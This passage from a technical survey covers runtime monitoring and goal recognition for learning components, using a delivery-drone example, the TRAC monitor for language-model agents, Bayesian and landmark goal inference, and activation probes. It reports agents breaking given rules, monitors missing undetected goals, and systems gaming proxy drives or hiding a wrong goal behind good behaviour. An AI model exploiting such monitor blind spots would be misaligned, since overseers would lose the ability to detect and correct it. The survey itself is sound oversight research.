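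At step 2 the rules produce (True ∧ ◇d) ∨ ◇(p ∧ ○◇d). This simplifies to ◇d, because any future with another pickup and delivery also contains a delivery. The monitor can now discard the pickup, and it never has to search the flight's history, because the remaining formula contains everything about the past that still matters.

### Why "eventually deliver" never fails

Suppose the drone stays on the pad at step 5. The remaining objective is still ◇d, and it will still be ◇d after a thousand more steps without a delivery, because the drone could always deliver on the next one. The monitor therefore cannot report a violation after any finite number of steps.

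Monitors for LTL therefore judge a requirement satisfied if every possible continuation would satisfy it, violated if none could, and undecided otherwise. Unlike the delivery rule, the no-fly rule can be violated by a single entry but never confirmed as satisfied during a flight, because the drone could still enter later. "Every order is eventually delivered" always stays undecided, because any outstanding order might still arrive and a future order might not.

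*Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) draws on earlier analyses which found that monitoring can ensure safety properties, meaning that something bad does not happen, but not liveness properties, meaning that something good eventually does. Much of what people mean by pursuing a goal is a liveness property, so this limit directly obstructs monitoring goals, and better software would not remove it.

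Rushby's remedy is a deadline. "The fuel pumps eventually run" becomes a safety property once it says that they must run at least once an hour. If the drone's delivery is due within three steps, the requirement is

d ∨ ○(d ∨ ○d)

Each step without a delivery removes one layer. The formula shrinks to d ∨ ○d, then to d, and finally to False.

The verdict comes only when the parcel is already late. A measure of progress can give earlier warning. Suppose the drone lands on the pad ten minutes before the deadline, still needing six minutes of flying to deliver the parcel, and the operator requires the remaining flying time to fall by at least one minute in every three. If the drone stays on the pad, the supervisor raises the alarm after three minutes, when seven minutes remain for the six-minute flight.

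Choosing the measure is difficult, however. If the supervisor uses the straight-line distance to the depot, it may mistake the useful detour around the river headwind for a lack of progress and trigger a false handover. If it uses the time remaining on the planner's own route, it relies on information from the component it is meant to check.

The supervisor can also predict whether a violation is coming. This is easier in practice with language-model agents, because the supervisor can run the agent several times from the same point and see what it does.

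### How TRAC works

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) introduces Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance (TRAC), a family of algorithms that check an AI system against linear temporal logic (LTL) formulas. TRAC uses only the system's inputs and outputs, so the operator can keep the same rules and the same monitor when the model changes.

The labeller determines which propositions are true at the current step. It can be ordinary code, a trained classifier or another language model. For a drone, the labeller could be a few lines of code that compare a position with a map. For a customer-service agent, it might have to classify whether a message greets the customer warmly, which may depend on the earlier conversation.

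The monitor progresses each formula using these labels and reports one of the three verdicts. Whenever a formula changes, it records a witness, which contains the step, the input and output, the labels and the remaining formula. An engineer can use this to trace how a violation happened. Many monitors compile their rules into an automaton, a fixed network of states and transitions. Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression because an operator can add or remove a rule without rebuilding anything, and a person can read what remains of each rule.

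They prove that TRAC's final verdicts are correct if the labeller makes no mistakes, so when it reports a violation, no continuation could satisfy the rule. Progression can leave a rule undecided when the outcome is already settled, but they cite earlier work reporting that this seldom happens with realistic rules. Another version of TRAC restarts each rule after a verdict, so it can count repeated violations and continue after a labelling error.

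The predictor samples several possible continuations from the agent, runs the monitor on each, and estimates the risk as the share that contain a violation. If three of ten continuations break a rule, the estimate is 30%. TRAC intervenes if the estimate reaches a threshold the operator sets. Because the samples come from the agent in its current state, the estimate reflects changes in the agent, unlike one from a behaviour oracle trained on an older version.

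However, the agent receives empty inputs after the first sampled step, so the predictions leave out any new information from its environment. In the tests, the predictions also covered only three steps. With a deadline twenty steps away, a predictor with that horizon would detect no violation until the last few steps, however little progress the agent had made.

The intervenor can respond in three ways. It can generate several outputs and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations. It can add a reminder to the agent's prompt, describing in plain language what remains of the threatened rule. Or it can replace the agent's output with one from a safer model. Replacing the output comes closest to a handover, but the substitute in the experiments was the same language model, instructed to follow the rules and given no instructions about the task. The substitute has a simpler purpose than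 the original agent, but nobody has proven it safe.

### TRAC against language-model judges

It takes less work to give a language model the log and the rules and ask it to find the violations. Alamdari and colleagues compared the two approaches on records of agents in three simulated settings. In the first, the agents planned lorry deliveries of 20 packages under 27 rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1. In the second, they cooked a meal in a text-based game, and in the third, they did a school-level science task with a thermometer. The agents had been told the rules but did not always follow them.

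The language-model judges received the log and the rules in plain English. Some also received examples of compliance and violation, and some received the correct labels for every step as well. TRAC used the same language models only for labelling and used progression to reason about time. Across 40 runs, Alamdari and colleagues measured each method's F1 score, which combines the share of reported cases that are correct with the share of actual cases that the method finds.

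TRAC scored highest throughout. Even with small models as labellers, it did better than the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges correct labels did not reliably improve their results, so their main difficulty was combining facts over time.

The labellers labelled 98 to 99% of propositions correctly in the science task and 87 to 99% in the cooking game, but all six models scored between 77 and 79% in the lorry task. A single wrong label can cause a serious error, because progression treats it as fact. If a labeller wrongly reported a delivery, the requirement ◇d would become True and the monitor would stop checking for a delivery.

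The comparison favours TRAC in one respect, because Alamdari and colleagues obtained the correct answers by running TRAC with perfect labels. TRAC could therefore lose points only through labelling errors, while a judge could also lose them by interpreting a rule differently. A second experiment is useful because its correct answers did not depend on how anyone had labelled an agent's actions.

In that experiment, language models read artificial logs of random animals, shapes, colours and numbers, and judged whether one event ever followed another. Half the logs satisfied this requirement. Smaller models began to make more mistakes when the events were about ten steps apart, and did little better than guessing at longer gaps. The strongest models stayed accurate with gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but their accuracy fell when the requirement branched into 16 possible sequences. More rules and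 more objects in each step caused further errors. Rewriting the requirements more precisely, or adding the LTL formula, did not reliably help.

The models included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, so the size of the gap may have changed. The judges also could not use tools. A model that wrote and ran a short program to check the log might have avoided many of the mistakes, but that is roughly what TRAC does. When a rule depends on the order of events, the evidence supports using a language model to recognise the events and ordinary software to keep track of them.

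### Whether intervention helped

Alamdari and colleagues then let TRAC intervene while agents worked. The tests used a smaller lorry problem with five packages, the cooking game, and a science task in which the agent had to mix paint to make a particular colour. The agents received the rules at every step. The predictor looked three steps ahead, and the version that chose among alternative outputs generated five of them. Each method ran 40 times in each setting.

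Agents broke fewer rules with TRAC than without it in all three settings. Every combination of model and setting improved under at least one of the three interventions, by varying amounts. The agents' reward for completing the task did not fall significantly, so the interventions did not prevent violations simply by stopping the work.

The experimenters chose models that could follow the instructions but still broke the rules fairly often, which made an improvement easier to detect. A stronger agent would commit fewer violations, so there would be less to correct. The results are violation rates, so they don't guarantee that any single run will be free of violations. The stopping-distance check therefore remains the better protection for the drone's no-fly zone, where even one violation may be unacceptable.

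The audit also used rules whose violation a monitor can detect. For example, an agent in the cooking game could take the knife only if it chopped, sliced or diced something within the next four steps. Alamdari and colleagues introduce their approach with a different rule, that every valid invoice must eventually be paid. A monitor could never decide whether that rule, as written, had been kept or broken. A company would have to add a time limit for TRAC to catch an agent that had stopped paying invoices.

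### Writing the right formula

Even a perfect monitor checks only the formula it is given. Goodloe, in *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification*, describes a self-driving car that must not hit pedestrians or behave erratically. Engineers could require five metres between the car and any object in its path. That rule is easy to check, but it may not be what the safety expert meant. Erratic behaviour is even harder to define in a formula, although an adult usually recognises erratic driving at once.

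The monitor must also be able to observe what the formula mentions. Goodloe, who works on monitoring at NASA, reports that getting these observations often causes serious delays, because the hardware is closed or the data are in the wrong form. Engineers sometimes have to change the requirement so that it depends only on what they can observe. Changing an accepted objective in this way carries a risk, because an operator who replaces "the customer has the parcel" with "the drone has released its load" has approved a slightly different goal.

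Some mistakes can be found before the system enters service. Goodloe's group, which monitors a formula for keeping two aircraft five nautical miles apart, used an automatic prover to check properties that any correct version must have. One is that the formula gives the same answer from either aircraft's point of view. The drone's operator could similarly prove that no late flight satisfies the delivery formula. Such proofs find errors in the written objectives but can't detect that an objective was left out.

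### Rushby's case for monitoring assumptions

Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, doubts that requirements are the right thing to monitor. *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?* (Rushby, 2008) calls them "too local" because a system in serious trouble often violates none of them. Developers of flight software test each part so thoroughly against its requirements that it rarely violates them. When something goes wrong, the requirements themselves are more often at fault, as with the fuel computers of an Airbus A340 in 2005. Rushby and Shankar go further and say the requirements are always at fault.

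He proposes to monitor the assumptions of the safety case instead. If engineers can turn part of the case into a proof, it has the form

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ C

which means that the system S satisfies the claim C as long as the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ are true. If the proof is sound and S is as described, C can fail only after at least one assumption has become false. A monitor that watches the assumptions may therefore give a warning while C still holds.

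For example, the claim that the drone stays out of the no-fly zone depends on an assumption about its braking, which can become false as the brakes wear. A monitor that checks the assumption can detect the wear the next time the drone brakes hard, perhaps many kilometres from the zone, while a monitor that checks only the claim detects nothing until the drone crosses the boundary.

Engineers have to know their assumptions before they can monitor them, and Rushby's *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* shows how software can help find them. His example is a pair of computers that perform the same calculation while a checker compares the results. An automatic tool searched for ways a wrong result could get past the checker. It first found that both computers could fail and produce the same wrong answer. After Rushby recorded the assumption that this does not happen and added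 the part that distributes sensor data, the tool found two more gaps. The computers might receive different data and still produce matching results, or both might receive the same wrong data. Once assumptions ruled out all three cases, the tool proved that the pair either gives the correct output or signals a fault.

Some assumptions are hard to observe. In 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth pitched wildly after a navigation unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although the unit's software assumed that at most one would be faulty. Rushby concedes that monitoring this assumption directly would not have been feasible, because detecting faulty components is the hard part of tolerating faults. In such cases he suggests learning how the software normally behaves in testing and raising an alarm when it behaves differently. This would produce many false alarms for a component that keeps learning,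 because the operator permits it to depart from its tested behaviour.

An incorrect assumption can also make a monitor dangerous. In 1997 an Airbus A300 was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second during an upset. Rushby recounts that the monitoring software treated this rate as implausible and reset the flight displays, so the pilots lost their instruments while they were trying to regain control.

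How strongly Rushby's objection applies to TRAC depends on the component. His argument that software rarely breaks its requirements holds for conventional flight software after exhaustive testing. But language-model agents in the TRAC experiments broke rules even though they received them at every step, so checking requirements is worthwhile for these agents. His other argument, that the requirements may be wrong or incomplete, applies to agents at least as much as to aircraft, and TRAC does not protect against this problem.

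MoDALAS does part of what Rushby recommends. Its goal tree checks requirements, and its behaviour oracle checks an assumption behind them, that the detector works about as well as it did in testing. When the dust rises, the rover slows down before it gets too close to anyone. But the assumption the designers chose is about the detector's competence, while the drone's problem is with the planner's goal.

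The operator can also monitor assumptions about goals if they have observable consequences. Suppose that during acceptance testing the planner stopped to charge only when a direct flight would have left less than 20% of the battery. The safety case could record this as an assumption, and TRAC or a similar monitor could check it as □(charging → needed), where the fixed planner calculates whether the stop is needed. The formula would fail on the first trip with an unnecessary stop, weeks before any parcel was late and while the goal model still gave the flight the highest score.

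That alarm alone would not justify a handover. The planner might have learned that the charger at the depot is often occupied, in which case stopping earlier is sensible. Rushby allows for this with responses to a broken assumption that range from recording it to starting a recovery. The alarm also depends on an engineer having thought to write a formula for when the planner charges. If the planner had come to prefer routes with a tailwind, or depots with short queues, that formula would still hold and no alarm would be raised.

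## Inferring the goal from the component's actions

In goal recognition, the supervisor compares the drone's flight with the flights that different goals would require, and finds the goal that best explains it. This means it doesn't need a separate rule for each habit the drone might pick up. For example, a turn towards the charging pad is evidence that the pad is the drone's goal, even if nobody has written a rule about charging.

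Recognising the drone's goal also helps the supervisor predict what it will probably do next, because a goal implies a destination. By comparison, a monitor that checks a written rule can report that the drone has just broken that rule.

### The goal recognition problem

A goal recognition problem consists of a domain, a start state, a set of candidate goals and the observations. The domain lists the possible actions and the preconditions, effects and cost of each. The observations are the actions the supervisor has recorded, possibly with gaps.

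The drone's actions are flying between waypoints, landing, charging and releasing the parcel, and the cost of each action is the time it takes. The drone starts at the warehouse with the parcel. The candidate goals are to deliver the parcel to the depot and to reach the charging pad.

Older methods look up the observations in a library of known plans. They suit a learning component badly, because the component may find routes that aren't in the library. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner instead use a general-purpose planning program that works out an optimal sequence of actions for any goal. This program is part of the supervisor and separate from the drone's own route planner. An earlier version of their method accepted a goal only if the observed actions fitted an optimal plan for it, so one wasted move could rule out the true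 goal. The version in this paper gives each goal a probability.

### Turning costs into probabilities

For each candidate goal G, the planning program calculates two costs. One is c(G, O), the cost of the cheapest plan for G that includes the observed actions O in the right order. The other is c(G, not O), the cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not. An ordinary planning program can find both if the engineers add a marker to the domain that becomes true once the observed actions have happened in order. The program solves the problem once with the marker required to be true and once with it required to be false. The difference between the costs is

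Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

If Δ is large and positive, an agent pursuing G could have reached it with much less effort by acting differently. If Δ is negative, avoiding the observed actions would have taken more effort.

Ramírez and Geffner assume that an agent is more likely to follow a cheap plan than an expensive one, with the probability of a plan proportional to e^(−β × cost). The constant β is a rationality parameter. At β = 0 costs make no difference to the agent's choice, and at a very high β it almost always takes the cheapest plan. Since the agent either performs the observed actions or doesn't, the two probabilities must add up to one, which gives

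P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

Bayes' rule then combines this likelihood with the prior P(G), the probability of the goal before the flight:

P(G | O) = P(O | G) P(G) / Σ P(O | G′) P(G′)

where the sum covers all the candidate goals.

Ramírez and Geffner give an example where the comparison with plans that avoid the observed actions matters. An agent that can move only horizontally and vertically starts by going up. Three possible goals lie above it, one straight ahead and the others to the left and right. Each goal has a shortest route that starts by going up. But only the goal straight ahead requires a longer route if the agent doesn't go up first, so it is the best explanation of the move.

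### The drone at the turn

Four minutes into an urgent flight, the drone leaves the direct route and turns towards the charging pad. The operator's prior is 95% for the depot and 5% for the pad, and β is 1.

| Goal | Cheapest flight with the turn | Cheapest flight without it | Δ | Likelihood of the turn | Prior | Likelihood × prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 13 min | 10 min | +3 | 4.7% | 95% | 0.0451 |
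| Pad | 8 min | 10 min | −2 | 88.1% | 5% | 0.0440 |

The probability that the drone is heading for the pad is 0.0440 / (0.0451 + 0.0440), or about 49%. The turn is almost 19 times as likely if the drone is heading for the pad, but the depot was 19 times as likely to begin with, so the two ratios nearly cancel out.

On a different route, the same kind of turn might have flying-time differences of +4 minutes for the depot and −3 minutes for the pad. The likelihoods would then be 1.8% and 95.3%, and the probability of the pad would be about 74% instead of 50%. The supervisor therefore needs good estimates of flying time, because a change of one minute in each difference can shift the probability this much.

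The prior matters just as much. With equal priors, which Ramírez and Geffner used in their experiments, the first turn would put the pad at 95%. A long good record can also make the supervisor slow to notice drift. Suppose ten earlier flights had each given evidence for the depot as strong as this turn gives for the pad. If the operator carried all that evidence forward, the pad would become the more likely goal only after twelve flights with the turn. If the operator instead allowed a 5% chance before each flight that further learning had given the planner the new goal, two such flights would be enough.

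### Accuracy with a planning program

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of problem, including spelling words with blocks, moving packages and attacking up to 20 servers. When half the actions were visible and the planning program found the optimal costs, the true goal was always among the goals the method ranked most likely. When only a tenth were visible, this happened in 75 to 100% of cases, depending on the problem. However, the visible actions were sampled from the whole plan and could include some from near its end, so recognising a goal from the first tenth of a flight is harder.

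Finding optimal plans is also slow. With 20 candidate words and half the actions visible, the block puzzles took nearly 24 minutes each. A faster program that stopped at the first plan it found took 53 seconds, but it included the true goal among its top-ranked goals only 54% of the time.

The formula is also approximate, because it considers only the optimal plan of each kind. If there were four equally short routes to the depot and the drone took one of them, the formula would give that choice a probability of one half, although one quarter would be more accurate.

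### Recognition during the flight

A supervisor has to repeat the calculation as each new observation arrives. With ten candidate goals and 50 observations, Ramírez and Geffner's method would need 1,000 runs of the planning program. *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains* (Vered and Kaminka, 2017) presents a method that needs at most 510.

One method calculates the fastest route to each possible goal once, at the start. After each observation, it adds the time the agent has already taken to the time of the fastest route from its present position to the goal. A goal's score is the original route's time divided by this total, so a goal scores 1 if the agent has lost no time on the way to it. After the drone's turn, four minutes have passed and the depot is nine minutes away, so the depot scores 10/13, or 0.77. The pad is four minutes away, so it scores 8/8, or 1. Scaling the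 scores to add up to 100% gives the pad 57% and the depot 43%, without any priors.

Two shortcuts save further time. The supervisor keeps its old routes as long as the latest position is closer to the leading goal's route than to any other. It also permanently discards a goal when the agent turns away from it by more than a set angle (120 degrees in the experiments).

Vered and Kaminka tested this on 220 simulated journeys through a three-dimensional space with ten candidate goals. The shortcuts cut the average planning time from 105 to 36 seconds. With them, the correct goal ranked first 40% of the time instead of 20%, because discarded goals could no longer outrank it. When the experimenters added nine more goals close to the existing ones, the correct goal ranked first only 26% of the time. Guessing among ten goals would be right 10% of the time, so the method does better than chance,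 but a supervisor that acted on the top-ranked goal alone would often be wrong.

Permanently ruling out goals is also risky when a component may change its goal. If the drone flew away from the pad during its first two minutes and the supervisor ruled out the pad as a goal, the supervisor could not count the drone's later turn toward the pad as evidence for that goal.

### From a recognised goal to a forecast

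For each candidate goal, the supervisor can work out the most efficient plan and use its remaining steps to predict what the component will do if it has that goal. Suppose the drone's parcel is due 15 minutes after take-off. If the drone is going to the depot, it should arrive after 13 minutes, on time despite the turn. If it is going to the pad, it should land there after 8 minutes and charge for 20, so the parcel will be late. The supervisor can therefore put the chance of a late delivery at about 49% when the drone turns, eleven minutes before the deadline. The probability at which the supervisor should hand over control depends on how harmful it would be to do so unnecessarily or to fail to do so when needed.

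Vered and Kaminka showed that such a forecast can be useful even when uncertain. In a simulated football field, one robot drove to one of four positions while a teammate had to reach the matching position to assist it. Averaged over the twelve combinations of starting point and destination, the teammate took about 9 seconds if it knew the destination in advance, 16 if it used goal recognition, and 23 if it waited for the first robot to arrive. The teammate could change direction if its first guess was wrong, but a drone that has made an emergency landing cannot easily resume its delivery.

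### Landmarks

*Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) avoids running the planning program, which takes most of the time. It uses landmarks, which are facts that every plan for a goal must make true at some point. In one example, a box has to travel from an address in one city to the airport of another, so at different points it must be in the truck, at the first city's airport and in the plane. Software extracts the landmarks for each goal once, and then only has to count how many the agent has achieved.

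In another example, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. It takes the E off the A and puts it on the D. It has then achieved 6 of the 10 landmarks for RED, 5 of the 10 for BED and 5 of the 11 for SAD, including those that were true at the start. RED leads BED by only one landmark because both need the E on top of the D. A more refined score weights each landmark by 1/k, where k is the number of candidate goals that share it, so that common landmarks count for less. RED then scores 0.58, SAD 0.44 and BED 0.42.

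Across 15 kinds of problem, the landmark methods took at most about 0.7 seconds, while Ramírez and Geffner's probabilistic method took up to about 1,200 seconds. Pereira and colleagues also report better accuracy, but mainly when their methods returned every goal that scored within 10 or 20 percentage points of the best. A longer list is more likely to include the true goal but is less useful to a supervisor that has to act on it. When no more than 30% of the actions were visible, the landmark methods were no more accurate than the other methods on most kinds of problem, and were sometimes less accurate.

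They can also rank the goals wrongly when one candidate goal lies on the way to another. If the drone usually stopped at a checkpoint on its way to the depot, every delivery would look like a trip to the checkpoint until the drone had left it. Pereira and colleagues note that any measure based on distance to the goal has this problem.

### Detecting an abandoned commitment

Sometimes the supervisor doesn't need to know the drone's new goal, only whether the drone has stopped pursuing the accepted one. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019) develop a test for this in *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments*. The test labels an action as sub-optimal if it increases the estimated distance to the goal and is not one of the next steps predicted from the landmarks. If sub-optimal actions make up more than a fraction θ of the total, the test reports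 that the agent has abandoned its commitment. It can also report this immediately if an action, such as dropping the parcel into the river, permanently destroys something needed for the goal.

In one illustration, a plane has agreed to deliver two boxes. It takes nine actions, two of which are sub-optimal because it flies to the wrong airport and back. With θ at 30%, the test allows 2.7 sub-optimal actions, so the plane still counts as committed. With θ at zero, the test would treat the commitment as abandoned even though the plane delivered both boxes.

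Each half of the test produces many false alarms when used alone. In a set of problems with lorries and drivers, only 19% of the actions that failed to match the landmark predictions were sub-optimal, as were 47% of those that increased the estimated distance. When the experimenters required an action to meet both conditions, they flagged every sub-optimal action and no others.

Pereira and colleagues then tested how well their method detected abandoned commitments on eight kinds of problem. When the method tolerated some sub-optimal actions, it raised no false alarms. It found 80 to 100% of abandoned commitments on six kinds of problem but only 60% on the other two, where its distance estimates were less reliable. Average times ranged from 0.4 to 5.4 seconds. Each kind of problem had only ten cases per setting, so one or two plans could change these percentages considerably.

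This test, like the rule about unnecessary charging, could detect the drone's habit on easy trips, because turning aside, landing on the pad and taking off again would all be sub-optimal on the way to the depot. It could also detect a preference for tailwinds, which the rule could not, if that preference made the flights longer.

The experiments assumed that the observer sees every action and that all actions take the same effort, which is not true of a drone flying in wind. Like a relaxed deadline, the tolerance also lets some drift go undetected. For example, a planner that wastes 9% of its actions on every flight will never exceed a θ of 10%.

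### Goals missing from the list

A supervisor that ranks candidate goals can recognise only those on its list. Suppose the drone turns towards a repair workshop that is not on the list, and the turn adds four minutes to the quickest flight to either the depot or the pad. The turn then has a likelihood of 1.8% under both goals. Because these likelihoods are equal, Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged, and the supervisor still reports a 95% probability that the drone is going to the depot.

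One remedy is to add a candidate goal called "something else". If the operator gives it a prior of 1%, subtracts that 1% from the depot's prior, and assumes that an unknown goal would produce the turn half the time, then seeing the turn raises the probability of "something else" to 22%. That is high enough to prompt an inspection, although the supervisor still cannot predict where the drone is going.

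Another option is to add new goals as they become known. This is easy with a planning program, which can calculate costs for any goal it receives. It is harder with methods that first train a separate model of how an agent would behave for each goal. *ODGR* (Shamir, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) defines a form of the problem in which the set of goals changes over time. Its algorithm trains models for a few base goals in advance. When a new goal arrives, the algorithm combines these models instead of training a new one, giving more weight to base goals that lie in a similar direction. The paper presents this as a proof of concept, in a simple grid without obstacles. Someone must still supply the new goals, so the method can help an operator who has just heard about the workshop, but it cannot discover that the workshop exists.

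### Goals that share their early steps

The drone's routes to the depot and the pad are the same for the first four minutes, so no calculation can tell which is its goal during that time. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's examples, an agent takes a slightly roundabout path across a grid with six candidate goals. Three wrong goals appear most likely at first, then one of those and a fourth, and the true goal becomes clearly the most likely only after the eleventh step. The detection delay therefore depends partly on the map, and a faster computer would not shorten it.

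The component could choose routes that reveal its goal sooner. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström propose a way to create "legible" plans, which help an observer tell the intended goal from the alternatives. The operator could require the drone to fly depot routes that separate early from the route to the pad, though some deliveries would take longer. A drone that then turned back towards the pad would be easy to notice.

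The supervisor can also choose when to observe. *Active Goal Recognition* (Amato and Baisero, 2019) treats observation as an action that takes time away from other work. In its example, a robot has to clean a bathroom, fetch food, and predict which of two doors a person will leave by so that it can open the right one. The paper combines the chores and the prediction into a single planning problem, which includes deciding when to observe the person. Similarly, an operator with one tracking camera and 50 drones could watch each drone as it reached the point where the routes divide.

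In Amato and Baisero's model, the person's goal never changes. That assumption is reasonable for someone crossing a room but not for a component that learns over months. An operator who used the method would have to allow for a possible change of goal before each flight, as in the calculation with the 5% chance.

### Irrational and still-learning components

The 49% result depends on β, which nobody can measure directly. With the same turn and the same prior, the probability that the pad is the goal would be 17% if β were 0.5 and 95% if β were 2. An operator could estimate β from flights whose goal is known, but a component that is still learning becomes more efficient with practice. An estimate from its early flights would later be too low, so the operator would underestimate how much a deliberate turn reveals about the goal. If the estimate were too high, the operator would mistake ordinary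 errors for evidence of a new goal.

The supervisor's estimates of travel time may also be out of date. If the drone has learned about the afternoon headwind but the supervisor's planning program doesn't account for it, the river detour will appear to add several minutes to a delivery. If the pad lies in the same direction, the supervisor could mistake a better route to the depot for a trip to the pad. Updating the program with current weather would help in this case, but the operator would have to notice each discovery like this and decide whether it was a real improvement.

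The goal-ranking experiments described here used simulated agents that kept one goal throughout each trial, and most of those agents followed plans from a planning program. None of these experiments tested a component whose goal drifted as it learned. The abandonment tests are closer to drift because some agents switched to a different goal, but those agents were not learning either.

### Rewards that explain the same flights

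Listing candidate goals avoids the harder problem of inferring how much the component values each of several things. Suppose the supervisor knows how many points the drone's learning signal gives for spare charge, but not the number it gives for punctuality, a. On an urgent trip, flying direct is worth a + 2 points and stopping to charge, which makes the drone late, is worth 14, so stopping is better if a is less than 12. On an easy trip, stopping is better whatever a is.

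A drone that stops at the pad on every trip therefore shows only that a is below 12. The same flights fit a planner that gives punctuality no value and one that gives it 11 points. These two planners would behave differently on an urgent trip if the charger was slow and stopping left the drone with only 70% charge, worth 10 points. With a at 0, the planner would still stop, because the direct flight is worth only 2 points. With a at 11, it would fly direct and score 13. A supervisor that had seen only ordinary days could not tell which to expect.

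Doubling every reward leaves the best flight unchanged, so a supervisor that only wants to predict the best flight can ignore the scale of the rewards. The scale matters when the component makes mistakes, because the likelihood formula depends only on β multiplied by Δ. Doubling the cost differences and halving β gives exactly the same probabilities, so the supervisor cannot tell from the flights whether the component has a strong preference that it follows carelessly or a weak one that it follows carefully. In the extreme case, a planner that skilfully made every parcel late would fly the same routes as one that valued punctuality but always chose its worst option.

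The supervisor can make progress only by adding assumptions, such as a fixed value for β or a list of goals, or by adding evidence. The operator can gather evidence by arranging trips on which the remaining explanations predict different flights, such as an urgent order on a day when the charger is slow. Such trips may be rare in the drone's ordinary work, which is one reason to look for evidence inside the planner's network as well.

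## Looking for the goal inside the component

A drone bound for the charging pad and one bound for the depot fly the same route for the first four minutes, so a supervisor that infers the goal from actions cannot tell them apart until the routes split. But the planner needs a destination before it can work out a route. If the supervisor could read that destination at take-off, it would know the goal four minutes earlier. It might also learn which goal led a drone to stop at the pad on an easy trip, which it cannot infer from the stop alone.

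Another reason to look inside the component is that a system with the wrong goal may behave well for as long as doing so serves that goal, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*.

Some components store their goals as data that a supervisor can read. If the component is a neural network that has learned its behaviour, engineers have to decode the goal from its internal activity. A language model's goal may also appear in the text it writes before acting.

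### Goals stored as data

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes AERA, a control architecture that writes much of its own program while it runs but keeps every goal in a readable form. Its basic unit is a fact, which combines a statement about the world with a time interval and a likelihood between 0 and 1. A goal is a fact about a desired state, such as "the parcel is at the depot between 14:00 and 14:15". Predictions have the same form, so the software can compare them directly with goals.

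Programmers supply the top-level goals, called drives. The system derives all other goals from models, which are small rules linking a cause to an effect. Suppose one model links flying to the depot with the parcel being there. The system can run this model forwards to predict the result of the flight, or backwards to turn the delivery goal into a sub-goal of flying to the depot. The system learns most of its models from experience and deletes those that predict badly.

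Whenever the system creates a goal, it also creates a monitor for that goal. The monitor collects evidence for and against the desired state. At the deadline, the system uses the piece of evidence with the highest likelihood to decide whether the goal has succeeded, and records the result as a new fact.

Before committing to a new sub-goal, the system simulates having reached it and runs its models forwards to predict the effect on the goals it is already committed to. If it predicts that none of them would fail, it commits to the sub-goal. If it predicts that one would fail, it drops the sub-goal when that goal has a greater expected value than the goal the sub-goal serves. It also drops a sub-goal when a more valuable one should achieve the same result.

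Expected value is urgency multiplied by likelihood, apart from a correction for goals the system expects to reach by other means. Urgency is

1 − h / (H + U)

where h is the time left before the goal's deadline, H is the longest such time among all the system's current inputs, and U is a positive constant. Suppose the drone considers stopping at the pad when its delivery is due in 11 minutes and a goal of recharging the battery is due in 30. With U at 10 minutes, the urgencies are 1 − 11/40 = 0.725 for the delivery and 1 − 30/40 = 0.25 for the battery. If both goals have a likelihood of 0.9, their expected values are 0.653 and 0.225, and the system drops the stop. A supervisor with access to the memory could see the proposal and its rejection before the drone had moved.

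But the likelihood depends on how reliable the learned models have been. If a month of storms cut the likelihood of an on-time delivery to 0.3, its expected value would fall to 0.218, and the drone would go to charge even though nobody had changed a drive. So the supervisor has to read the commitments as well as the drives.

Nivel and colleagues do not let the system rewrite the part that manages its drives, or top-level goals, because it might then overstep its designers' constraints. Many drives describe something no sensor can detect, so programmers must link each one to an observable event. In the demonstration, the system learned to conduct an interview by watching two people. One of its drives was to please the interviewer, and the programmers counted this as achieved when the interviewer said "thank you" or asked a new question. A system could learn to get the interviewer to say "thank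 you" without pleasing them, and its memory would still list the approved drive.

### How a probe works

The drone's planner is a neural network with no such list. It turns inputs into outputs through layers of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier, trained separately, that takes these activations and predicts something about what the network is processing. To build one, the operator could record the planner's activations at take-off, label each flight "depot" or "pad", and fit the weights w and the constant b in

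P(pad) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·a + b)))

where a is the list of activations. The planner itself does not change.

This is a linear probe, which can only use a weighted sum of the activations. A larger probe can find information in more complicated patterns, but it may also compute part of the answer itself. For example, if the probe received the order details and the battery level, it might compute the likely destination even if the planner had not chosen one.

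Labels are harder to get than activations. The operator needs flights on which the planner was pursuing the pad, ideally before any drift occurs, and might have to train a copy of the planner to prefer the pad to get them. If all those flights began with a low battery, the probe might learn to detect low charge instead of the goal. The operator could check for this by testing the probe on full-battery flights to the pad and low-battery flights to the depot.

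### Decoding a map and a plan

Arghal and colleagues tested probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model from OpenAI, as it moved through grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time towards a marked goal cell.

Arghal and colleagues first studied the agent's behaviour. Its moves became less accurate as the grids got larger and had more walls, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key every time. When they removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves took it towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

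They then recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. The probe received these activations and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Repeating this for every cell produced a map. On 11 × 11 grids, a small neural network classified 75.7% of cells correctly and a linear probe only 39.1%. The probe also labelled several cells around the true goal as the goal, but the cell it rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the right one, even on the largest grids.

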